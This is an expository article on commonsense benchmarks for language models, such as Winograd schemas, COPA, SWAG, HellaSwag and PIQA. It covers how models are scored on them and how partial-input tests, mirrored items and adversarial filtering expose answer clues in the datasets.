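# Commonsense benchmarks for language models and the adversarial tests built against them

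## What commonsense benchmarks ask and how a language model answers them

Commonsense benchmarks are sets of short questions about everyday life that researchers use to test how much computer programs grasp of what people take for granted, such as that objects have sizes and that people act for reasons. One of the best-known questions is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big ..." Almost any English-speaking adult answers "the trophy", usually without noticing that "it" could have meant the suitcase. For most of the 2010s, programs did little better than guess on such questions. Around 2018 and 2019, pretrained language models began to score close to people. These are neural networks that learn to predict words in a large body of text before any training for a particular task. But many of the same models failed when a word or two in a question changed, and researchers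 went on to build questions to make models fail. Researchers still disagree about whether the failures reveal missing common sense or something less interesting about the models or the questions.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge and its twin items

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the trophy question's format in 2010. Two years later, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described it in full in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* and proposed it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. They objected that a program can too easily evade questions in conversation by joking or changing the subject, and that two judges may disagree about the same transcript. A program that must choose between two answers can't evade the question this way, and marking its answer doesn't require an expert.

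Each sentence in their collection is paired with a nearly identical one that has a different answer. Changing only "big" to "small" in the trophy sentence makes the suitcase the answer. Such a pair is called a "Winograd schema" after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis included an example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence. For the test, an examiner picks one sentence at random from each pair.

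Guessing rules that ignore the swapped word don't work on the twins. A program might always pick the noun nearest to the pronoun, the subject of the sentence, or the noun that is more common in print. Such a rule looks only at words that both twins share, so it must give both the same answer. The answers that the test counts as correct are opposite, so the rule is right about exactly one of the two, and its expected score on a twin drawn at random is 50%. As *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out, a program can beat chance only by using the swapped word.

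The swapped word may still give away the answer if it is associated with one of the nouns. Levesque and colleagues cite a sentence in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because it was going so "fast" or so "slow". Racecars and speed often appear together in print, so a program that counts neighbouring words gets a strong hint. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They also ruled out a sentence in which women stop taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can ignore the rest of the sentence. A sound schema had to be "Google-proof", meaning that searching a large body of text should not help much. Trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so, they argued, a reader choosing between them has to work out that things fail to fit when they are too large or when their container is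 too small.

The collection only partly met this standard. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports that Trichelair and co-workers found 37 of 273 sentences (13.6%) in which the correct noun is more strongly associated with the rest of the sentence than the other noun is. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. The reviewers, who include Davis and Morgenstern, call Google-proofing the hardest of the original constraints to meet.

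Good schemas were also slow to write. Davis wrote about three an hour, and the collection stopped at 285 sentences. Researchers often use only the first 273 so that they can compare new results with old ones. A set of that size can easily distinguish guessing from human performance of around 95%, but it is much worse for ranking two strong models, because a score of 90% on 273 items has a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

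At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six entrants scored 58% on a preliminary set of unpaired pronoun questions. By November 2019, a system had scored 90.1% on the 273 sentences. In their retrospective, Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had built the challenge, concluded that it had been easy for people and easy to mark but had failed as a test of commonsense reasoning.

### The main benchmarks

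Later builders wanted thousands of items, each consisting of a question, its answer options and its official answer. They got them from existing text and from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The subject matter also spread well beyond pronouns. COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is as old as the Winograd schemas and still fairly small. In one of its items, a man fell unconscious, and the two options for the cause are that an assailant struck him on the head or that an assailant took his wallet.

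*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is built from pairs of consecutive video captions. A program is given the first caption and the start of the second, and must pick the real ending from four options. A language model wrote the three wrong options, called distractors. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) uses the same format, but adds how-to articles from WikiHow and has wrong endings written by a stronger model. One of these endings is advice that drivers stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

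Other benchmark builders had people write the distractors, and had to keep the wrong answers from being easy to spot. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) drew on ConceptNet, a database of simple relations between everyday concepts. A worker saw one concept, such as "river", with three others that stand in the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its answer. An option that is wrong for one question is therefore right for another, much as in the Winograd twins. Each question also has two more distractors, for a total of five options.

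*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) takes many of its wrong answers from honest answers to a different question about the same scene, because people who write wrong answers on purpose tend to do so in a recognisable style. If Alex has spilled food all over the floor, for example, having slippery hands is a good answer to what came before but a bad answer to what Alex will want to do next. For *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), workers browsed a do-it-yourself website for inspiration and wrote down a practical goal, a way to reach it, and a "trick" that sounds similar but fails. To make an outdoor pillow, the correct answer is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the trick replaces the bag with a tin can.

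WinoGrande is a larger, crowd-written version of the Winograd test, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of its schemas flawed and well short of Levesque's rules. WinoGrande, SWAG, HellaSwag and PIQA were all filtered using models to remove material that gave away the answer.

| Benchmark | What an item asks | Source of the items | Number of items | Chance | People |
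|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (2011) | Which of two events is the likelier cause or result | Written by hand | 1,000 | 50% | – |
| Winograd schemas (2012) | Which of two nouns a pronoun refers to | Written by experts, in twins | 273 or 285 | 50% | 92% |
| SWAG (2018) | Which of four endings comes next | Video captions; machine-written distractors | about 113,000 | 25% | 88% |
| CommonsenseQA (2018) | Which of five concepts answers a short question | Crowd workers, from ConceptNet | 12,247 | 20% | 88.9% |
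| Social IQA (2019) | Why someone acted, how they feel, what they do next (three options) | Crowd workers, from a database of everyday events | 37,588 | 33.3% | 84.4% |
| HellaSwag (2019) | Which of four longer endings comes next | Video captions and WikiHow; machine-written distractors | 70,000 | 25% | 95.6% |
| PIQA (2019) | Which of two methods achieves a practical goal | Crowd workers, prompted by do-it-yourself instructions | about 21,000 | 50% | 94.9% |
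| WinoGrande (2019) | Which of two nouns fills a blank | Crowd workers, prompted by WikiHow topics | about 44,000 (12,282 after filtering) | 50% | – |

The human scores in the last column, which has none for COPA or WinoGrande, were not all measured the same way. The SWAG figure of 88% is the majority vote of five workers on 100 items, while a single worker scored 82.8%. A model at 85% would therefore score above the single worker but below the majority vote. PIQA's 94.9% is also a majority vote, but from workers who had passed a qualifying test. Talmor and colleagues took a majority vote of five workers without that screening. On Social IQA, people missed the official answer on about one item in six, so a model's answer that differs from the official one is not always wrong.

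### Scoring whole sentences

Much of the early evidence concerns one model, RoBERTa-large, which Facebook's AI laboratory released in 2019. It has about 355 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* that it was trained on 160 GB of text, a mixture of books, news, web pages and stories. RoBERTa-large is a masked language model, which means that during training some words in a passage are hidden and the network learns to predict them from the words on both sides. BERT, an earlier model from Google, is also a masked language model. Left-to-right models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 predict each word only from the words before it.

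A masked model fills gaps. It does not answer questions, so a researcher has to turn the answer options into something that it can rate. One method is to write out each option as a complete sentence and ask which sentence the model finds more probable. The trophy question becomes two sentences, one ending "because the trophy is too big" and the other "because the suitcase is too big". Zhou and colleagues rate a sentence S of n words by the average log-probability of its words:

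Score(S) = (1/n) Σ log P(w_k | context_k)

Here w_k is the k-th word, and the sum runs over all n words. For a left-to-right model, the context is everything before the word, and the sum is exactly the log-probability of the whole sentence. For RoBERTa-large, the context is the entire sentence with the k-th word masked. The researcher masks each word in turn, records the probability the model gives to the missing word, and averages the logarithms. Each prediction also uses the later words, so the sum is only a proxy for the sentence's log-probability. Every log-probability is negative or zero, so without dividing by n, a long ending would usually score lower than a short one.

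The trophy sentences have 14 words each. The next table shows two words from each sentence and assumes for simplicity that the log-probabilities of the other twelve always add up to −12.00. All the numbers are invented and use natural logarithms, so a log-probability of −1.20 corresponds to a probability of about 0.30, and −2.30 to about 0.10.

| Sentence ends | Second "trophy" or "suitcase" | "big" or "small" | Other twelve words | Score |
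|---|---|---|---|---|
| …the trophy is too big | −1.20 | −1.39 | −12.00 | −1.04 |
| …the suitcase is too big | −1.61 | −2.30 | −12.00 | −1.14 |
| …the trophy is too small | −1.27 | −2.53 | −12.00 | −1.13 |
| …the suitcase is too small | −1.05 | −1.20 | −12.00 | −1.02 |

The model's answer is the option with the higher score, meaning the one closer to zero. This imaginary model picks the trophy for "big" and the suitcase for "small", so it gets both twins right. If it instead always favored the word "trophy" in that position, with a probability of 0.40 against 0.10 for "suitcase" whichever adjective followed, it could get the second twin wrong. If the last column of probabilities for "small" stayed roughly as it was (0.10 after "trophy", 0.30 after "suitcase"), the two scores would be −1.09 and −1.11, and the model would wrongly pick the trophy. It would still associate "small" more strongly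 with the suitcase, but its preference for the word "trophy" would outweigh that association.

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, RoBERTa-large used this method zero-shot, meaning with no training on the items, and answered 69.3% of the Winograd questions correctly. It scored 76.1% on SWAG and 50.0% on the video-caption part of HellaSwag. A version of GPT-2 of nearly the same size scored 56.9%, 59.7% and 33.8%. RoBERTa-large had far more training text and also used context from both sides, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of the two helped. But BERT-large also beat GPT-2 on all three, despite having less training text, which suggests that context from both sides helped.

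Sentence scoring measures how probable a sentence is under the model, which depends on its wording as well as on whether it makes sense. A sensible sentence with a rare word can score lower than a foolish one made of common words, so a wrong choice under this method is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant fact.

### Training a scoring layer

The other common method is fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model gets further training on example items from the benchmark. Bisk and colleagues describe the usual arrangement. The model reads the question together with one option, then the question with the next option, and so on. A special marker accompanies each of these texts, and at the top of the network the marker's position holds a list of numbers, h, that summarises the whole text. A small added layer turns h into a single score. In the version that Sap and colleagues used for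 BERT and GPT, the score is

l = W₂ tanh(W₁h + b₁)

where W₁, W₂ and b₁ are new parameters that start out untrained. A softmax then converts the scores of all the options into probabilities that sum to one: option i gets exp(l_i) divided by the sum of exp(l_j) over every option j. The training loss, known as cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the official answer received.

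Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two options of a PIQA item score 2.0 and 1.0. The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The loss is 0.31 if the official answer is the first option and 1.31 if it is the second. Over thousands of items, training adjusts the new layer and the pretrained network beneath it to lower the loss. RoBERTa-large reached 77.1% on PIQA's test items with this method, about 18 points below people. Bisk and colleagues found that some training settings left models, especially BERT, near chance, and they followed the standard practice of trying many settings and reporting the result from the one that did best on a separate validation set.

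Fine-tuning tends to raise scores but makes them harder to interpret. The training and test items are usually random samples of one collection. If that collection contains an artifact, an unintended pattern that gives away the official answer, the pattern appears in both samples, and the training loss does not penalize the model for using it. Kocijan and colleagues also worry that a fine-tuned model may be able to use its knowledge for only one task. For example, it might apply the fact that small objects fit in large containers when resolving a pronoun, but not in other tasks.

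### How researchers test chat models

Current chat models are left-to-right models with extra training in following instructions, and they can answer benchmark questions in writing. The examiner puts the question and its lettered options into a prompt, the model writes a reply, which may include reasoning before the answer, and a script looks for the chosen letter. This method matches how people use chat models, but the score also depends on the wording of the prompt, randomness in the reply, and whether the script recognises an answer in an unexpected form.

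Where the examiner can read the model's probabilities, there is an alternative close to sentence scoring. The question stays fixed, each option follows it in turn, and the examiner adds up the log-probabilities of the option's words alone:

log P(option | question) = Σ log P(o_j | question, o_1, …, o_{j−1})

The option with the highest total log probability is taken as the model's answer, sometimes after dividing each total by the option's length. A variant compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and so on. Scoring whole options dates back to early language models. Talmor and colleagues tested one on CommonsenseQA by attaching each answer to the question and picking the most probable result. It scored 25.3%, where guessing gives 20%. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities, which is one reason written replies are now so common in testing.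 The same model can score differently on probabilities and on written replies, so comparisons between models mean little unless the method is the same.

Even when a language model writes out its reply to a multiple-choice question, it is choosing among options that someone else supplied. Kocijan and colleagues looked through 48 tasks labelled as common sense in BIG-bench, a large public collection of language-model tests, and found only one that let the model answer in its own words.

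### Ways to check a score, and what a failure could mean

A good score may reflect common sense or a shortcut, which is a rule that exploits an artifact instead of using the intended reasoning. Researchers have four main ways to find out which.

One way to check a benchmark for unintended clues is to hide part of each item. A model that sees only the four endings of a story should do no better than chance. If it does much better, the endings must contain clues to the answer. This partial-input test is better evidence about the dataset than about the model, because a model that could use the clues may not rely on them when it sees the whole item.

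Adversarial filtering changes the dataset before testing begins. The builders run a model, called the adversary model, over the candidate items and remove or replace those it answers easily, hoping to eliminate the artifacts as well. The resulting items are hard for that particular model.

Altering existing items tests a model's consistency. Zhou and colleagues, for example, paired "People usually like wealth" with "People hardly like wealth" and then replaced "like" with "hate", which should make the other sentence the sensible one. Other alterations only reword the item and should not change the answer. A natural measure for twins and other matched items is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gets both items right. The imaginary model that always chooses "trophy" scores 50% on single items and zero on pairs.

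Finally, people can write new questions while testing them on a model, and keep the ones it gets wrong. This method finds failures that nobody had thought to look for. It cannot measure how common these failures are, because the writers discard the questions that the model answers correctly. Some questions may also have been kept only because their official answers are doubtful.

Even when the official answer is sound, a single wrong answer could reflect any of three gaps in common sense. The model may lack a fact, such as that an object larger than a suitcase will not fit inside it. It may have the fact but fail to apply it, so that it answers correctly when asked directly about the rule on sizes but still picks the suitcase in the trophy question. Or its answers may be unstable, right in one wording and wrong in another that any reader would treat as equivalent, so that neither answer reliably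 predicts what it will do next. Telling these apart takes more than one question about the same piece of knowledge.

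## Tests that hide part of the question

Partial-input tests hide part of each item, usually the question, to check whether a model can find the official answer from the rest. Most researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on stripped items and test it on other stripped items, which measures how much a model could learn from the options alone. A few take a model already trained on complete items and remove the question only at test time. This comes closer to measuring what the model ordinarily does, although the stripped items are unlike anything in its training.

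Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because chance ranges from 20% to 50%. It helps to calculate how much of a model's margin over guessing survives:

retained share = (score with part hidden − chance) / (score on complete items − chance)

A value of 0 means the model can only guess without the hidden part, and a value of 1 means hiding it makes no difference.

### SWAG without its context

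On SWAG, where the task is to pick the real continuation of a video caption, fine-tuned BERT-large scored 86.7%, close to the 88% of a human majority vote. Zellers and colleagues retrained and retested it on altered versions of the dataset to find out what it had learned. Without the context, it scored 74.8%. When they kept the context but shuffled the words of each ending, its score fell by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier system had scored on intact items.

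The strangest result is that a model does almost as well when the words in each ending are scrambled. "The man throws the dog a ball" and "the dog throws the man a ball" contain the same words, so a reader needs their order to judge which is plausible. The model must instead rely mainly on which words appear. An older and weaker language model wrote the three wrong endings, and its word choice evidently differed from that of people describing videos.

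Zellers and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. BERT needed only 64 to beat the earlier system, but more than 16,000 to get near human level. They took this as a sign that BERT was mostly picking up the dataset's patterns during fine-tuning. The learning curve is weak evidence for that, and weaker than the results on the damaged datasets, since a model might also need many examples to learn which of two sensible endings a caption writer would choose.

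Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) got nearly the same result in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. BERT scored 80.9% on complete SWAG items and 70.0% on the endings alone, and the retained share is 0.81 in both studies. They doubted that SWAG was a suitable test of common sense, but thought the 10.9 points BERT gained from the context showed some grasp of the situation.

### Words that predict the answer

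The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task shows more clearly what such clues look like. Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that would connect the two. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The official warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the distractor is that they all do. BERT-large's best run out of 20 scored 77%, three points below people untrained in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspiciously good, since the items supply none of the background knowledge about monopolies and search engines.

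They looked for single words that predict the answer and defined three quantities for a word k in a dataset of n items:

- applicability, α_k: the number of items in which k occurs in exactly one of the two options
- productivity, π_k: the share of those items in which the option containing k is the official answer
- coverage, ξ_k = α_k / n

The strongest word was "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. A program that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when the word doesn't help, would score 57% over the whole dataset. On the test items alone, where the productivity of "not" is only 52%, it would barely beat guessing. Yet BERT, trained and tested on the warrants with no claim or reason, reached 71% in its best run, so it must have used other, subtler clues.

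Niven and Kao went further and attributed all of BERT's performance to such clues. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score of 71% by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two, for a total of 77%. This sum proves little, because the best runs of separately trained models need not add up. In a more convincing experiment, they negated each claim, so that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and swapped the official answer and the distractor. Each warrant was then right once and wrong once across the original and altered items. BERT trained on the original items never scored above 53% on this combined set.

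### How a mirrored item cancels a clue

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on COPA, the test of causes and results, in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*. One COPA item reads "The woman hummed to herself. What was the cause for this?" The official answer is "She was in a good mood", and the distractor, "She was nervous", lacks the word "a". In 106 of the 500 training items, "a" occurs in only one of the two options, and that option is correct 57.5% of the time. The imbalance is small, but a model can combine many such imbalances. RoBERTa-large, trained on the options alone, scored 59.6%.

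The mirrored item keeps both options and changes the first sentence to "The woman trembled". Now "She was nervous" is correct, and a preference for "a" leads to the wrong answer. A model trained on both items stops using this clue because it raises the total loss. Suppose a model uses only the options and gives "good mood" a probability p. The options are the same in both items, so p is too. The loss is −log p on the original and −log(1 − p) on the mirror, and the total is lowest at p = 0.5. A model that gives "good mood" 0.73 because of the "a" has a total loss of 0.31 + 1.31 = 1.62, compared with 1.39 for a model with no preference. To get below 1.39, the model has to use the sentence about the woman.

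Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues wrote 500 mirrored items and called the enlarged training set Balanced COPA. They also split the original test items into 190 "easy" ones, which the options-only model got right in all three runs, and 310 "hard" ones.

| Model | Training items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-large | 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% |
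| BERT-large | 1,000 balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 500 original | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 500 balanced | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1,000 balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT's 12-point gap between easy and hard items nearly disappears with balanced training. RoBERTa's gap is harder to interpret. The paper's abstract says RoBERTa does not appear to rely on the clues, while the body allows for some reliance. An older program that counted word associations, and never trained on COPA, has the same 6.3-point gap as RoBERTa, so the easy items may be easier for reasons other than the clues. But balanced training of the same size lowers RoBERTa's score on the easy items by four points and leaves its score on the hard items unchanged, as expected if the clues had been worth a few points. Either way, RoBERTa answers 85% of the hard items correctly, so it is not getting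 most of its COPA score from the wording of the options.

*Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, found the same pattern. RoBERTa-large scored 90.5% on easy items and 83.9% on hard ones, and 90.0% and 88.1% after balanced training. The paper also reported a much worse case, Commonsense Explanation, in which a model reads a false statement such as "He drinks apple" and picks one of three reasons why it makes no sense. RoBERTa-large scored 85.4% when given only the reasons, where chance is 33.3%. The most predictive word was again "not", which is unsurprising because the right reason is often that something cannot be done.

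### What balancing leaves behind

Mirroring cancels clues within the options, but not associations between an option and the rest of the item. For example, "trembled" and "nervous" tend to occur together, and earlier programs that did little more than count such pairings reached 71.4% on COPA.

Winograd schemas were supposed to be unsolvable by word association, but in about 13.5% of them one of the two candidate nouns clearly goes better with the rest of the sentence. Trichelair and colleagues scored several systems separately on these associative sentences and on the others. A version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters got 91.9% of the associative sentences right and 65.7% of the others. Association made those sentences much easier, but there were too few of them to raise the overall score, 69.2%, by more than three or four points.

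In the argument task, balancing the data did not remove every clue. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on the mirrored version, and its best run scored 83.1%. With the claim hidden, it scored exactly 50%, which was almost inevitable because each reason and its two warrants appear twice with opposite answers. With the reason hidden, it scored 78.5%, because the combination of claim and warrant still predicted the answer after mirroring.

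Branco and colleagues count a high score with part of the item hidden as a sign of shortcuts, but the hidden part may have been redundant for anyone. A person who reads only the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly could probably guess the supporting assumption, that other search engines redirect to it, without seeing the reason, which adds little.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can remove every cue a model could exploit, and they call it a lost battle in their subtitle. Builders can balance how often single words appear with each answer, but a stronger model may exploit combinations of words that they didn't check. RoBERTa's success on a dataset where BERT had scored no better than chance fits this argument, but RoBERTa may also have succeeded because it reasons better.

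### Where the clues are strong and where they are weak

Branco and colleagues applied the same test to PIQA and CommonsenseQA and got very different results. On PIQA, which asks for the better of two ways to reach a practical goal, RoBERTa-large scored 79.5% on complete items and 73.5% without the goal. On CommonsenseQA, its score fell from 73.8% to 21.8%, where chance is 20%.

| Benchmark | Hidden part | Score with part hidden | Full score | Retained share | Source |
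|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense Explanation | False statement | 85.4% | 93.8% | 0.86 | Kavumba and colleagues |
| SWAG | Context | 74.8% | 86.7% | 0.81 | Zellers and colleagues |
| PIQA | Goal | 73.5% | 79.5% | 0.80 | Branco and colleagues |
| Argument task, original items (best runs) | Claim and reason | 71.2% | 77.0% | 0.79 | Niven and Kao |
| COPA | First sentence | 59.6% | 87.7% | 0.25 | Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues |
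| CommonsenseQA | Question | 21.8% | 73.8% | 0.03 | Branco and colleagues |

CommonsenseQA probably resists these tests because its questions come in groups of three, in which each question's answer is a distractor for the other two. This design is close to mirroring and was part of the original dataset.

Nobody has identified PIQA's clue. Branco and colleagues found no single word with enough productivity and coverage to explain the score. They also checked for memorization by looking for test items that share text with the models' pretraining data. About 13% of PIQA items did, but RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the rest. Some of the clue may be common sense, since blowing into a tin can, the distractor in the outdoor-pillow item, is bad advice whatever the goal. Branco and colleagues reply that the wrong solutions are not always so obviously nonsensical.

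Branco and colleagues also attacked the models with a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the answer changes. In one science question, replacing "ability" with "capacity" in a wrong option made RoBERTa choose it. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 79.5% to about 31% on PIQA and from 73.8% to about 54% on CommonsenseQA. The PIQA score could fall below chance because the program keeps searching for a change that works, so these figures describe the worst case, not the effect of a typical rewording. The study also accepted looser paraphrases than an earlier one had recommended, and some of the swaps may have changed the meaning. The smaller drop on CommonsenseQA is consistent with the partial-input results, but its items are also short and offer fewer words to swap.

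### Removing the question after training

All the models in the table above were trained on stripped items. In *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2022) instead tested a RoBERTa system trained on complete items, without retraining it. They deleted the question in one probe and replaced it with one from an unrelated item in another. In their view, an unbiased model would then choose at random.

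With the wrong question, RoBERTa still picked the original official answer in 72% of PIQA items (chance is 50%) and 61% of HellaSwag items (chance is 25%). On aNLI, which asks which of two events best explains what happened between two observations, it did so in 59% of items, where chance is 50%. On Social IQA it did so in 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Social IQA, which has many distractors that are correct answers to other questions, again held up best. Shen and Kejriwal concluded that the question affects the model's choice, but less than it should.

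In another probe, they replaced the official answer with an option from an unrelated item, leaving no right answer. RoBERTa tended to choose one of the original distractors, which at least share a topic with the question. So the model was using the question, but perhaps only to identify its topic. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system*, point out that real users also ask questions to which none of the available options is right.

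Shen and Kejriwal's 2022 study includes a small check on a larger model, UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters and was not fine-tuned separately for each benchmark. It scored 75% on PIQA with the goal and 58% without it, whereas RoBERTa still scored 73% without it. This suggests that RoBERTa learned much of its preference from PIQA's own training items. But the comparison is rough, because each score comes from three samples of 50 items and UnifiedQA scored 68% when it was given the wrong goal.

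### HellaSwag and the "Lorem ipsum" test

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, applied the method to ten newer models without training them on stripped items. Eight had between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and two had 32 billion. The researchers compared each model's choice on the complete item with its choice when given only the endings, which they call a zero-prompt evaluation. On average, 68% of choices stayed the same, with a range from 50% to 74%. When they replaced the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler text for the eight small models, between 55% and 71% stayed the same.

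Chizhov and colleagues infer that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That reads too much into the number. Two sets of mostly correct answers have to agree often. Qwen 2.5, one of the 32-billion-parameter models, gave the official answer to 92% of items with the question and 70% without it when it replied in writing. Those two scores alone force an agreement of at least 62%, and the measured figure was 70%. It is more useful to look at the items that a model gets right only with the question:

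| Model and method | Right both times | Right only with the question | Right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B, probabilities | 43% | 19% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B, probabilities | 60% | 24% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B, written reply | 67% | 25% | 3% |
| OLMo 2, 32B, written reply | 45% | 41% | 5% |

The question clearly helps all the models. But the scores in the first column are still a problem for HellaSwag as a benchmark, because a model that can answer 70% of the items without the question has little room to improve when it is given the question.

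The clues are easy to find. Chizhov and colleagues had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label all 10,042 validation items. It marked at least one distractor as nonsense in 84.5% of items, but marked the official answer as nonsense in only 1.5%. Llama 3.2 also did better when the official answer was the longest option, getting 72% of those items right and 59% of the rest.

They then filtered the items down to a set they call GoldenSwag. The filter for nonsensical or ungrammatical questions removed the most items, over 4,000. Other filters removed items with ungrammatical options, doubtful official answers, several equally good answers, or options of very different lengths. Of the remaining 2,601 items, they dropped 1,076 that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the question. That left 1,525 items, nearly all from WikiHow.

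On GoldenSwag, the small models' zero-prompt scores fell below chance, largely because the last filter removed the items that these same models could answer without the question. A score below chance suggests that the wording of the remaining options now points slightly away from the official answer. Models not used in the filtering would give a fairer test of whether the clues are gone.

### Whether a model ignores the question when it has it

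The main objection to all these tests is that a model may be able to answer without the question but still use it when it is available. Most people, asked to choose between four endings without seeing the story, would pick the one that makes the most sense, but this would not show that they ignore the story when they have it.

A small calculation shows why ordinary items can't settle the matter. Suppose that two models, on seeing only the options, both give the official answer a probability of 0.73 and the distractor 0.27. The first model makes strong use of the question, which multiplies the odds of the fitting option by 9. The second barely uses it, and multiplies them by 1.2. (The numbers are invented.)

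| | Official answer, original item | Official answer, mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Strong use of the question | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Weak use of the question | 0.76 | 0.31 |

Both models answer the original item correctly with or without the question, so a zero-prompt test cannot distinguish them. When the item is mirrored so that the other option is the official answer, the first model changes its answer and the second does not. Pair accuracy on mirrored items therefore distinguishes between the two explanations.

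Existing evidence of this kind is mixed. BERT failed on the mirrored argument items after training on the originals. On COPA, both BERT and RoBERTa learned from mirrored items with little loss of accuracy, which they could not have done using only the options. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used two measures of what influences BERT's predictions and found that the model draws on relevant knowledge. But the paper studied tasks such as CommonsenseQA, where the options reveal almost nothing about the answer, so the finding may not apply to SWAG or PIQA.

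Branco and colleagues also found that their RoBERTa model trained only on PIQA scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA, far above the 20% expected from guessing. A clue found only in PIQA's wording could not have produced that score, so the result counts against the idea that the model learned only a shortcut from PIQA.

A model might also work out the missing question from the answer choices. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), cited by Chizhov and colleagues, studied "choices-only" prompts and gave the two possibilities in their title as "Artifacts or Abduction". Abduction means inferring the most likely explanation for what one sees. In one HellaSwag item, the four endings have a man wrapping a pair of skis, ripping off tiles, holding a Rubik's cube or pulling up roofing. Two of the endings suggest work on a roof, so a reader can guess the subject and rule out the other two. That takes some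 everyday knowledge, even if it isn't the knowledge the item was written to test.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by giving people the options alone. If people also reach 70%, the options contain ordinary clues to what makes sense. If people score at chance while models reach 70%, the models are using patterns that only a program would notice. Mirrored items, which keep the same options but change the goal so that the wrong one becomes right, would remove both kinds of clue. They can't always be written, though, because some distractors don't suit any obvious goal. It is hard to think of a reason to blow into a tin can, for example.

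## Benchmarks filtered by a model to remove easy items

Partial-input tests find clues in benchmarks already in use. Builders use adversarial filtering to try to remove such clues before release, by discarding or replacing items that an adversary model answers easily. SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande all went through a version of this procedure. At release, the best models scored 15 to 48 points below people on them. Later models closed most or all of each gap, which raises the question of what the filtering had removed.

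### How the builders of SWAG filtered its distractors

Given a pair of captions such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano" and "She nervously sets her fingers on the keys", Zellers and colleagues cut the second one after its subject and had a small language model write 1,023 different endings for it. Most stayed on topic but made little sense, for example "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll". Each item held nine of these endings at a time, and the rest stayed in reserve. The filtering then ran in a loop:

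1. Split all the items at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. On the 80%, train a classifier, known as the discriminator, to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. Let it score the endings in the other 20%. A generated ending counts as easy if it scores lower than the real one.
4. In each of these items, replace up to two easy endings with reserve endings that score higher than the ones they replace.
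5. Go back to step 1 with a new split and a new discriminator, and stop when its accuracy no longer falls.

Suppose the real ending scores 2.0 and three generated ones score 0.4, 1.1 and 2.6 (the numbers are invented). The first two are easy, so the program might swap them for reserve endings that score 1.9 and 2.3. The random split matters because the discriminator never judges an item it has trained on. It can only succeed through patterns that hold from one item to the next, and an artifact is a pattern of that kind. Zellers and colleagues express the goal as a high leave-one-out error:

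I(D, f) = (1/N) Σ L(f trained on D without item i; item i)

Here D is the dataset, N is the number of items, and L is the loss on the item left out. If I is high, even a model trained on all the other items does badly on the one left out.

The discriminator for SWAG combined four small networks, which used the length of an ending, how predictable its words were, which words and short phrases it contained, and the order of its common words and parts of speech. Zellers and colleagues limited the networks to features of style because style should not reveal what happens next in a video. Over the rounds of filtering, the discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

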